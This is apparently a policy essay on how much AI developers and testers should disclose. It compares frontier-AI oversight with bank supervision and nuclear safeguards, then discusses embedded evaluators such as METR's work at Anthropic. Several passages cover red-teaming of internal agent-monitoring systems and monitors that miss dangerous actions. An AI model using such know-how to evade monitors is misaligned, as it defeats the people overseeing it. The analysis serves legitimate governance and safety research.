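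These countries have a stronger claim to a warning than to the model. A notice could give the expected release date, the general kind of danger, the systems most at risk and a contact at the developer. It would not explain how to carry out an attack or require the recipient to employ AI specialists. Governments could still limit testing to institutes that meet strict security standards.

The developer's home government could pass the warning on. The Seoul commitments list "home governments" as recipients of details that companies cannot publish, so other countries depend on those governments to share them. In late 2026, American agencies told their British counterparts about the encryption weaknesses through classified channels. That worked for a close ally, but a country with poor relations with Washington could not count on the same treatment. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has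 promised to use his country's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards, which could include a rule on warnings.

A confidential warning is hard to keep secret once dozens of governments have it. If the warning contains nothing that would help an attacker, the developer might as well publish it, so that it also reaches local authorities and private companies that foreign ministries might not think to tell.

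### Chinese developers and their government

Chinese developers must disclose a lot to their own government, but much of it serves to control content. Under interim rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, a company whose public-facing service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. Officials who inspect a service can also require the company to explain the sources, scale and labelling of its training data. A separate rule from 2021 gives makers of network products two days to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry.

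Unlike the American review, these duties are compulsory. The rules on generative AI apply only to services for the public in China, so a company can use a powerful model internally without triggering them. Other governments also receive no information through these duties, and a Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments, such as Zhipu, would share the details it withholds from the public with Beijing.

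Foreign officials can learn more from the weights that several Chinese companies publish. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without needing an agreement with the company or with Beijing, and any other government with enough computers and skilled staff could have done the same. But governments get this access only on the day of release, at the same time as attackers.

### What publication offers everyone else

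Governments that receive nothing in confidence can still use what others publish. Any country could learn from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) report on Mythos Preview how well the model attacked a simulated company network. AISI also shares evaluation software. In June 2026 it released more tools, building on its earlier Inspect toolkit, so other institutes can run similar tests without building everything themselves. If AISI had kept its results and tools secret, a country such as Kenya would have had to rely on the developer's own account or repeat the work.

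Developers usually publish results when they release a model or afterward, which is too late for governments to prepare. OpenAI's early public warning about Astra was an exception. It gave every government almost as much notice as American officials can get under the executive order, but only governments with early access could check whether OpenAI had described the danger correctly.

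## How banking and nuclear regulators handle confidential information

The US government has examined national banks in private since 1863, and a 1980 law protects details of how nuclear plants guard against attack. AI testing is only a few years old, so these systems offer a much longer record of what secrecy under government supervision can do. Bank regulators keep secret almost everything that examiners learn or conclude, while nuclear regulators publish most of their safety findings and withhold a defined set of security details.

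### What a bank may not reveal about itself

Confidential supervisory information is the American legal term for what bank examiners learn and conclude about a bank. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the Federal Reserve defines the term broadly to include nonpublic information that the agency created or obtained in its supervisory, investigatory or enforcement work, and anything derived from that information.

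The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has a similar rule. The OCC owns its examination reports, including the copies in banks' files, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) forbids anyone who receives such material to disclose it without the OCC's written permission, with narrow exceptions. The OCC (2019) has reminded banks that the ban covers their own ratings. Under the rating system, called CAMELS, examiners grade each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), both overall and on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

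Even a bank with a grade of 1 is forbidden to advertise it. If strong banks could publish their grades, depositors would assume the worst of any bank that stayed silent, and the unravelling that Milgrom described would expose the weak ones.

Bank regulators give two reasons for keeping this information confidential. In a proposed rule, the OCC (2026) warns that uncontrolled disclosure could drive away customers and investors and lead to bank runs, in which depositors all try to withdraw their money at once. It also warns that examiners would soften their criticism and banks would become wary of sharing information. AI companies make the second argument too, that confidentiality encourages candour. The first has no close equivalent in AI, because news that a bank is weak can make the bank fail, whereas news that a model deceives its users does not make the model more deceptive.

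Bank regulators can also resist handing examiners' opinions and recommendations to someone who is suing a bank, under the bank examination privilege, which judges developed. The privilege does not cover purely factual material, and a judge can override it for good cause. Only the regulator can waive it, so a bank can't do so by releasing a report. Banking Perspectives' *Are Banking Regulators Special?* points out that much of this tradition of secrecy lacks a solid basis in federal statute. One criminal law forbids examiners to disclose their results, but no federal statute explicitly forbids anyone else to reveal a rating.

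### What a bank must tell its investors anyway

A bank with publicly traded shares still has to tell investors material facts about its business. The confidentiality rules allow this because they mainly protect examiners' views of the bank and the copies of documents that examiners hold. The OCC gives the example of a business plan. Under its proposal, the copy a bank gives its examiners would be confidential supervisory information, but the copy on the bank's own computers would not. Similarly, a bank that has lost money on property loans must report the loss but may not disclose that examiners had criticised the loans.

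CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues that bank managers tend to disclose bad news too late because volunteering it is certain to attract scrutiny from regulators, while staying silent only might lead to a lawsuit. The post mentions the bank NYCB, whose shareholders sued it for allegedly hiding material information about its real estate losses.

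An AI company that reports a problem in confidence can keep it from the public even more easily, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no general duty to publish every material fact about a model. Some information about banks is confidential, but banks must also make a large amount of data public. Every commercial bank files a detailed financial report each quarter, whether or not it has public shareholders.

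### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a critical review of its own supervision of the bank and released many of the letters and ratings that it would normally have kept confidential. The Federal Reserve's *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* lists these documents. Their release let outsiders compare what examiners had known with what they had done.

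The bank served technology companies and grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Because 94% of its deposits had no federal insurance, most depositors had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they doubted the bank.

The Federal Reserve had issued 54 supervisory findings to the bank's parent company since 2019, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022. A finding is a written instruction to fix a problem, called a "matter requiring attention" or, if more urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". Only six of the 31 open findings concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. Nearly half were about technology and data. In testimony published by the House Oversight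 Committee (2023), a banking-industry witness complained that examiners had neither ranked their findings nor directed them at the risks that brought the bank down.

The records show how slowly the examiners escalated:

- On 2 November 2021 they issued the six liquidity findings. They also considered declaring the company's governance deficient, but decided that they lacked support for it, since a previous team had rated the company satisfactory only months earlier.
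- On 31 May 2022 they issued urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit.
- On 17 August 2022 they lowered the bank's overall grade from 2 to 3, "less than satisfactory".
- On 15 November 2022 they issued their first finding on interest-rate risk, although they had noticed deficiencies in three successive annual examinations.
- On 1 December 2022 they warned senior officials in a memo that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and that the bank would take losses if it had to sell bonds to pay them.
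- In January 2023 they agreed to lower the bank's grade for market risk, according to Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

The bank failed before that last downgrade took effect. A planned agreement committing it to fix its problems was still in draft almost seven months after the August downgrade.

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* blames an approach that was "too deliberative" and kept gathering evidence in search of consensus. Staff also described pressure from above, after 2018, to reduce the burden on banks and to prove more before acting. In 2021 they told the company to expect a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, on its technology problems, but then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also criticises supervisors for not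 adapting as the bank grew. Federal Reserve staff in Washington rated the San Francisco office's supervision "strong" or "effective" every year, so a second layer of confidential review also missed the failure.

### What depositors could have known

The most important number, the size of SVB's unrecognised losses on its bonds, was already public. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, writes that bank analysts knew well that these losses were huge but had no particular motive to complain to regulators, and that large depositors paid little attention. At the end of 2022 the bank reported equity of about $15 billion, but at market prices its equity would have been about minus $3 billion. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion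 the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the day after.

The public did not know that Silicon Valley Bank had failed its own liquidity tests, or that it had responded to bad results by changing the assumptions in its models. Depositors would have learned a good deal about the bank's management from those facts, but much less from its confidential supervisory ratings. In 2021, when the bank was building up the risks that destroyed it, it was rated "satisfactory" overall and "strong" for liquidity. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* identifies concerns in one examination letter that could have justified a lower management rating at the time.

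SVB's failure weakens both the case for relying on confidential supervision alone and the case for relying on publication. Examiners had full access and legal powers but acted too slowly, while investors had good public data but did not act until the bank itself alarmed them. Readers of an AI company's safety report could also fail to act in time if they have no reason to study it until something goes wrong.

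SVB's failure alone is weak evidence of how often confidential supervision works. Gopalan and Granja (2023) studied the secret ratings of American banks in *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*. After interest rates began rising in spring 2022, examiners lowered the market-risk grade of about 16% of the banks they examined in the most exposed fifth and 8% in the least exposed fifth. Before that, they had lowered it for about 6% of the banks they examined, regardless of exposure. Banks downgraded for market risk or liquidity later held fewer long-term securities and more cash. Examiners were not significantly more likely to downgrade banks that depended on uninsured deposits, which was SVB's other weakness.

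Gopalan and Granja caution that the riskiest banks might have retreated without prompting, and that they could not follow the banks for long. Their study is still better evidence for supervised secrecy than anything available on AI. It was possible because the regulators let researchers study confidential records and publish the overall results. AI testing bodies could do the same without naming a company or describing a flaw.

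### Whether to publish the ratings

According to Tarullo, a bank knows when examiners are too strict and can appeal to the examiners' superiors or to a friendly member of Congress, but the public cannot see when examiners are too lenient. He adds that harm from lax supervision may appear only years later, whereas residents can often notice increased pollution fairly quickly. The same imbalance exists in AI, where a developer will object to a test it thinks is unfair, but nobody outside will object to one that was too easy.

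Publishing the grades would be one remedy. Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make their secret ratings public* argues that publication would force regulators to defend their judgements. It notes that when regulators wanted to tell banks more about their own ratings in the 1990s, opponents predicted that this would damage supervision. An opinion piece in The Hill replies that a grade is a fallible judgement, and that examiners would face enormous pressure to grade generously if grades were public, especially when rating large banks.

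*Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) discusses a 2008 analysis by Prescott, in which bankers have more reason to distort what they tell examiners if the information will become public. But Prescott assumes that they have some reason to distort it even if it stays confidential. Confidentiality therefore only reduces the incentive, because a bad grade has consequences even if only regulators see it. A compromise would be to publish grades after a delay, when they are less likely to cause a bank run but outsiders can still use them to judge the examiners.

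### The published stress tests of 2009

Bank regulators departed from their usual secrecy during the 2008–09 financial crisis, when investors did not trust large banks' accounts. The Federal Reserve and other agencies estimated how much each of the 19 largest American bank holding companies would lose in a severe recession. Bankers feared that any official statement about a weak bank would cause a run, but the agencies published their method on 24 April 2009 and each company's results on 7 May.

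The regulators projected total losses of about $600 billion over two years. Ten companies needed to raise a combined $75 billion in capital, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America. No bank run followed the release of these results. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any company that could not raise it privately, so depositors who learned of a shortfall also knew how it would be covered. The regulators kept their ordinary examination grades secret throughout.

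In a 2010 study of the companies' share prices, Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the New York Federal Reserve found that investors had largely worked out in advance which companies would need capital, but not how much. Shares fell further where the shortfall was larger than expected, so publication gave investors new information even about companies they already distrusted. In 2017, Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner found that the results of the later annual tests still moved prices and trading, most of all for riskier companies. They found no sign that investors had stopped doing their own research.

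The value of publishing stress test results depends on the quality of the test. In July 2010 European regulators released results for 91 banks, and only seven failed. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but within months the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of the country's banks. Readers trusted the American test more because it projected severe losses and its figures let them compare banks.

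The closest equivalent for AI would be a government test of every developer's strongest model under the same conditions. The regulator would publish the scores but could withhold the tasks. It would also need an equivalent of the Treasury's promise, such as the power to keep a model off the market until the developer had fixed it. Otherwise the public would learn of a danger and have to wait for the company to decide what to do.

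### Changes to banking secrecy in 2025 and 2026

American bank regulators have recently become more open with banks, but in ways that help the public less. In October, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to seek public comment on the models and scenarios in its annual stress tests. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said that regulated companies should face clear standards and that the agency wanted to avoid litigation. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Bowman (2025) described the change as fulfilling an earlier public commitment. Tarullo notes that publishing the scenarios in advance lets banks see the test before they take it.

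This choice is harder for AI testers because a developer that knows the test tasks can train a model on them, whereas a bank that knows the scenario can rearrange its investments to suit it.

The OCC went further in August 2026, admitting that its current framework "generally over prioritizes confidentiality relative to other interests", including banks' business needs and the public's ability to hold the agency accountable. Its proposal would let a bank share confidential supervisory information without prior approval in six situations, such as negotiating a merger or hiring a senior executive, subject to safeguards like a signed confidentiality agreement. The proposal would also drop the rule's reference to criminal penalties, which the agency thinks has discouraged banks from asking for permission.

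The text allows banks to share the information only with specified recipients, although the OBA (2026), a bankers' association, described it as allowing them to "publicly share" it. A bank still could not advertise its grade. The public would gain mainly from another provision, under which the OCC would normally release records on request once they were 25 years old. The agency reasons that by then few of the people involved still work at the bank, and the criticisms no longer describe it. It has asked whether a different period would be better. Companies replace AI models within months, so 25 years would be far too long for information about them, but the same reasoning supports some expiry date.

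In November 2025 the Federal Reserve also revised its rating system for large companies, so that one can count as "well managed" even if examiners rate its governance and controls deficient. Under the new system, SVB's parent company would have counted as well managed in August 2022, seven months before it collapsed, because its ratings for capital and liquidity were satisfactory and only its governance rating was deficient. American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that more banks now qualify. Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Floats Bank Rating, Regulatory Threshold Changes* (2026) reports that Bowman also wants CAMELS ratings to focus on material financial risk.

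Outsiders can follow these changes because the agency announced them, but they can't see whether examiners have also become more lenient in applying the rules. Tarullo calls it "stealth deregulation" when an agency's leaders weaken supervision by instructing staff in private, without the notice and public comment that a rule change would need. He thinks recent appointees are already limiting supervision substantially. The White House's secret framework for testing AI leaves even more room for stealth deregulation, because outsiders don't know what its rules were to begin with.

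### Safeguards information at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants, like AI developers, have information that would help attackers. Someone who knows a plant's patrol times and alarm locations has a better chance of breaking in. In 1980 Congress added section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act to protect such details, which are called safeguards information. They are not classified, so a plant's private operator can handle them without the procedures used for military secrets.

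Section 147 restricts information only if it meets two conditions. The information must identify a particular operator's detailed security measures, its procedures for controlling and accounting for nuclear material, or the location of equipment vital to safety. Its release must also be reasonably likely to cause significant harm by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely. An embarrassing report on a plant's maintenance fails the first condition, and a general remark that a plant has armed guards would fail both.

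Congress also limited how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian plants, could use the power. The NRC must apply "the minimum restrictions needed" to protect public health and safety or national security. It may not use the Act to withhold the routes and quantities of nuclear waste shipments from the public. It also may not use section 147 to withhold anything from the responsible committees of Congress. People who want a document can challenge its designation in court.

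The 1980 law also required the NRC to report to Congress in two ways. Whenever it issued a rule or order under section 147, it had to identify the type of information it meant to protect and explain why the restrictions were the minimum needed. Every quarter, it had to report how it had applied those rules, what it had withheld and why. Both reports were required whether or not an outsider had noticed that information was missing.

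Under Part 73 of the NRC's regulations, a person who wants to see safeguards information ordinarily needs a work-related reason, an FBI criminal-history check and a background check showing that they are trustworthy. Some officials are exempt from the checks. Anyone who discloses the information without permission can face a civil penalty, even if they don't work for a plant, and a wilful violation can be a crime.

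Under nuclear regulations, an inspection report that describes an uncorrected defect in a plant's security stays secret. Once the plant fixes the defect, officials decide whether they can release the description, based partly on whether other plants have similar systems. AI developers could apply the same rule to methods for getting past a model's safeguards, since a method that one company has blocked may still work on a competitor's model.

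### Public inspections and private ratings

The NRC is much more open about whether plants are safe. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, it publishes inspection reports and performance figures for each plant, and grades significant findings by colour. For problems that could contribute to an accident in the reactor core, inspectors estimate how much the problem raised the yearly chance of core damage:

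| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | From 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

A problem that raised the yearly risk by 1 in 50,000 would therefore be rated yellow. Under a published scheme, more serious findings lead to more inspections and, at the extreme, a shutdown. A resident can see how worried the regulator is and what it should do next without understanding the engineering.

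The NRC treats security findings differently. It publishes a letter saying whether an inspection found a problem of more than very low significance, but describes the problem in a separate, unpublished report. It also stages mock attacks on plants at least once every three years, and sends Congress a classified and an unclassified report on the results each year. In both cases the public learns that the inspection or mock attack took place and roughly how it went, as with the divided hacking report described earlier.

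Published grades can still be wrong. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's published assessments had shown little sign of trouble because they were based on what its inspectors found, and the inspectors had not found the corrosion. Publishing an AI company's test results would likewise not reveal problems that nobody had tested for.

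The nuclear industry also rates itself in private. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so a poor grade embarrasses a company in front of its peers. Insurers also use the grades when they set premiums, so a company with a poor grade pays more.

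INPO gives some of its reports to the NRC on condition that the agency not release them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, a group linked to Public Citizen sought some of these reports. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had submitted voluntarily and would not normally release. The court reasoned that companies would otherwise stop volunteering it. American AI developers could make the same argument about what they tell CAISI under voluntary agreements. This is one reason the public may learn less from a voluntary scheme than from a compulsory one.

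Joseph Rees argued in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked because one company's accident could ruin the whole industry. AI developers share that fear to some extent, and the Frontier Model Forum gives them a place to exchange warnings. But American utilities mostly served separate regions and had little to lose by helping each other, while AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. INPO is also backed by a regulator that can close plants and whose own findings are open to the public. Confidential exchanges between nuclear companies therefore supplement public oversight, much as pilots' confidential reports supplement public accident investigations.

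### What AI oversight has borrowed so far

| Feature | Banking | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent examiners | Dedicated teams for large banks | Inspectors based at plants | Not required by the American order or the three reporting laws |
| Power to demand information | Yes | Yes | European Commission, but not CAISI, the NSA or UK AISI |
| Penalties and orders | Fines, removal of managers, closure | Fines, orders, shutdown | Fines under state and EU law; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model |
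| Agreed measures | Capital and liquidity ratios | Estimated chance of core damage | Developers mostly choose their own tests and thresholds |
| Regular public data | Quarterly financial reports | Inspection reports and performance figures | System cards and transparency reports, in no common format |
| What is secret | Nearly everything examiners create or obtain | Listed security details whose release would do harm | Whole categories of state reports; nearly everything about the federal review |
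| Public review after a failure | Inspector general's report after a large loss | Published investigations, without security details | Not required |

AI secrecy resembles bank secrecy, but AI lacks most of the features that make secrecy tolerable in banking. A bank examiner who learns something alarming can demand more documents, fine the bank or remove its managers. By the end of 2022 the Federal Reserve had 15 full-time staff supervising SVB's parent company, about half the technical staff that CAISI's whole budget would support by the estimate given earlier, and they still acted too late. An AI tester with less time, fewer colleagues and no power to compel developers will probably do worse, so the public has more reason to want a second source of information.

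*Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* (2024), by Merlin Stein and colleagues, draws lessons for AI from nine auditing regimes in other industries. It recommends that public bodies participate directly in the most sensitive tests of AI models, partly because of the confidential information involved. It estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety.

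Other writers are more doubtful about such comparisons. Tarullo calls bank supervision a function with few parallels elsewhere in administrative law. Bank examiners mainly supplement detailed, binding rules on capital and liquidity, and AI has no comparable rules. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject non-proliferation as a basis for AI policy because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Their objection applies most strongly to attempts to keep whole capabilities secret. It hardly applies to a rule that protects one company's passwords, unrepaired weaknesses and monitoring systems, because these secrets are specific to one site, like a nuclear plant's patrol times.

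The lack of agreed measures is harder to overcome. Engineers can estimate the chance of core damage because reactors have known components and decades of recorded failures. Even banking's much simpler measures misled people about SVB, whose capital ratios looked healthy because the rules let it leave out losses on its bonds. Nobody can yet put a comparable number on the chance that a company loses control of an AI model. A coloured grade for that risk would mostly express the grader's opinion, so readers would need to see the reasons for it too.

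The nuclear definition of a secret would be easier to copy, because it does not depend on measuring risk well. A law on AI could list the details that companies and officials may withhold, such as working attacks, unrepaired flaws and how model weights are protected. It could require a finding that disclosing each kind of detail would probably cause harm, restrict no more than necessary, and make the agency report regularly on what it had withheld. SB 53 similarly requires companies to justify their redactions, but it exempts all incident reports from public disclosure, even harmless ones. Under the nuclear approach, California's emergency office would have to publish the harmless parts of those reports.

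The duty to explain bank failures would also work well for AI. Since 1991, an inspector general has had to investigate when a bank's failure causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, a threshold now set at $50 million, and the report becomes public. The investigator can read confidential files and interview the bank's examiners. A law could require the same kind of investigation and public report after any AI incident above a set level of harm. With access to both the developer's and the government's records, the investigator could establish what officials knew beforehand and whether they failed to act on a warning. The threshold would have to be low enough to include incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which did modest damage but provided a valuable warning.

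## Outside auditors as a third route

An outside evaluator can read material that an AI company will not publish while the company is still building a model, whereas an inspector general investigates a bank after it has failed. The evaluator can then tell the public what the material shows. Readers may never see the evidence, so whether they should believe the conclusion depends on how much the evaluator could examine, who paid for the work, and who had final approval of the text.

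### Working inside the company

Most outside evaluators test a model remotely, sending it tasks over a connection like the one customers use. They learn what the model can do, but not how the company uses it internally or whether anyone reads the alarms when an agent misbehaves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that evaluators instead work in the developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work.

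METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also found new weaknesses. The two groups' investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was harder. They had six days at OpenAI, could not query the model involved, and had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

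Evaluators who work on site don't need copies of sensitive files on their own computers, but they are more likely to come across secrets unrelated to their task. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out of the building and making them wait before taking certain other jobs. Companies may also worry that evaluators will find something that leads to a lawsuit.

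The idea gained support from AI companies in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar commitment. By mid-October, METR had started work at Anthropic on these terms, and Anthropic was also using SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

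### How much to publish, and who may cut it

Charnock and colleagues list four things the public could receive from an assessment. Each gives readers more information than the one before and puts the company at greater risk.

| What the public receives | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No secrets leak, so the company may allow deeper access | Nobody outside can ask what the evaluator found or whether the company acted |
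| A statement that a review took place | Outsiders notice if reviews stop | The company can advertise the review as if it were an approval |
| A summary report | Readers learn the conclusion | They have to take the evaluator's judgement on trust |
| A detailed report | Specialists can check the reasoning, and other developers can copy good safeguards | It takes longer to write and clear, and may reveal weaknesses or trade secrets |

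The paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months, covering the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would see each report before publication and have a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether the redactions mattered to the conclusions.

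Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitoring system misses a fifth of dangerous actions because it does not read one log. Under this rule, the company could remove the log's name, since knowing it would help someone evade the monitor. The company would have to leave in the finding that the system misses a fifth of dangerous actions.

The rule is harder to apply when the finding and the secret are nearly the same thing. For example, the figures that show how fast a company is improving its models are also the ones a competitor would most like to have. Someone outside the company should help decide whether it is withholding such figures to protect a secret or to protect its reputation.

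Outside review of redactions, like SB 53's rules on redaction, does not cover material that a company never put in its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not review whether the company was right to leave this evidence out.

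### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the fullest trial of embedded evaluation so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. That is roughly 140 person-days on one question at one company. By the earlier estimate, CAISI could spend about the same amount of time on all the risks from one model combined in a 30-day review.

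The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and benchmarks, including scores for unreleased models. METR could also see when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive a chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

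Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago. That claim is broader than METR's finding, which does not cover open-ended work whose results are hard to grade.

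Part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the lower estimate is that the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make their later rise look too steep.

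METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but it called the 80% figure substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. In informal polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these estimates little weight. A researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait weeks for the computers to run it.

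METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report at the same time. The public version left out the uncertainty in the private one, and METR thought it understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the acceleration as roughly twofold would have been more informative than describing it as less than twofold.

### What a reader can infer without the evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than Charnock and colleagues recommend. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but found it hard to describe some of the redactions without revealing the redacted information.

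Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the company's stated grounds that the details could help competitors go faster. That is a serious reason if faster AI development is dangerous. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Readers can still check some of the reasoning. METR published its index estimates and the range that other assumptions gave, so a statistician can judge whether "about twice" is a fair summary. The 80% share for AI is much harder to check because some of the evidence METR used to weigh competing explanations is redacted. The stated reason for the redactions suggests that Anthropic has methods worth copying, but readers can't infer much from it because it would apply equally well to plain figures on computing power.

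An evaluator's conclusion is also more convincing when the company would have preferred a different one. Suppose a reader thinks a company's risk is equally likely to be high or low, and that the evaluator is equally likely to be careful or friendly to the company. A careful evaluator is right 80% of the time. A friendly one reports low risk 95% of the time, whatever the actual risk.

The probability that the evaluator reports high risk is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425 if the risk is high, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 if it is low. A report of high risk therefore raises the probability of high risk from 50% to 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.125), or about 77%, while a report of low risk raises the probability of low risk from 50% to only about 60%. If the published evidence showed that the evaluator was careful, either report would raise the probability of its conclusion to 80%, so withholding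 the evidence weakens a report of low risk more than a report of high risk.

By this reasoning, METR's criticism of the August report deserves a good deal of trust, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to want it. METR's agreement that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low deserves less trust, at least from a reader who doubts METR's independence. The estimate of the acceleration falls in between. It supported Amodei's public warnings, and it also made the company look successful.

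A second evaluator with the same access could reach its own conclusion before reading METR's. Anthropic could also agree to release the redacted evidence after a fixed time, since a method for speeding up research is worth less once competitors have found it.

### How independent METR is

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment. It accepted free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models, and used most of them to analyse data. Its *Updates* page reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it hardly needs fees from the companies it reviews. But METR relies on AI companies for access and tokens, and a company can withdraw both. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part of that standard more clearly than the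 operational part.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

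METR's published record partly answers the concern about social ties. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. It criticised the staff survey's sample size and question framing, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would probably not have published that. Friendship could still soften an evaluator's judgement in ways that outsiders never see, and METR has admitted omitting some unflattering claims to protect its working relationships.

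The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away, and they can recommend penalties. METR can publish its criticism, or resign publicly if Anthropic blocks it, which could embarrass the company but wouldn't stop a training run.

Collecting secrets from several competing companies also makes evaluators a target for thieves. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for unreleased models, which only the researchers directly involved discuss. It had two security incidents earlier this year. In one, attackers stole a key to models that were already public, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they did not reach anything sensitive.

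### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks for outside audits without settling any of these questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page document with President Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not break into computer systems.
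2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both the internal and outside auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

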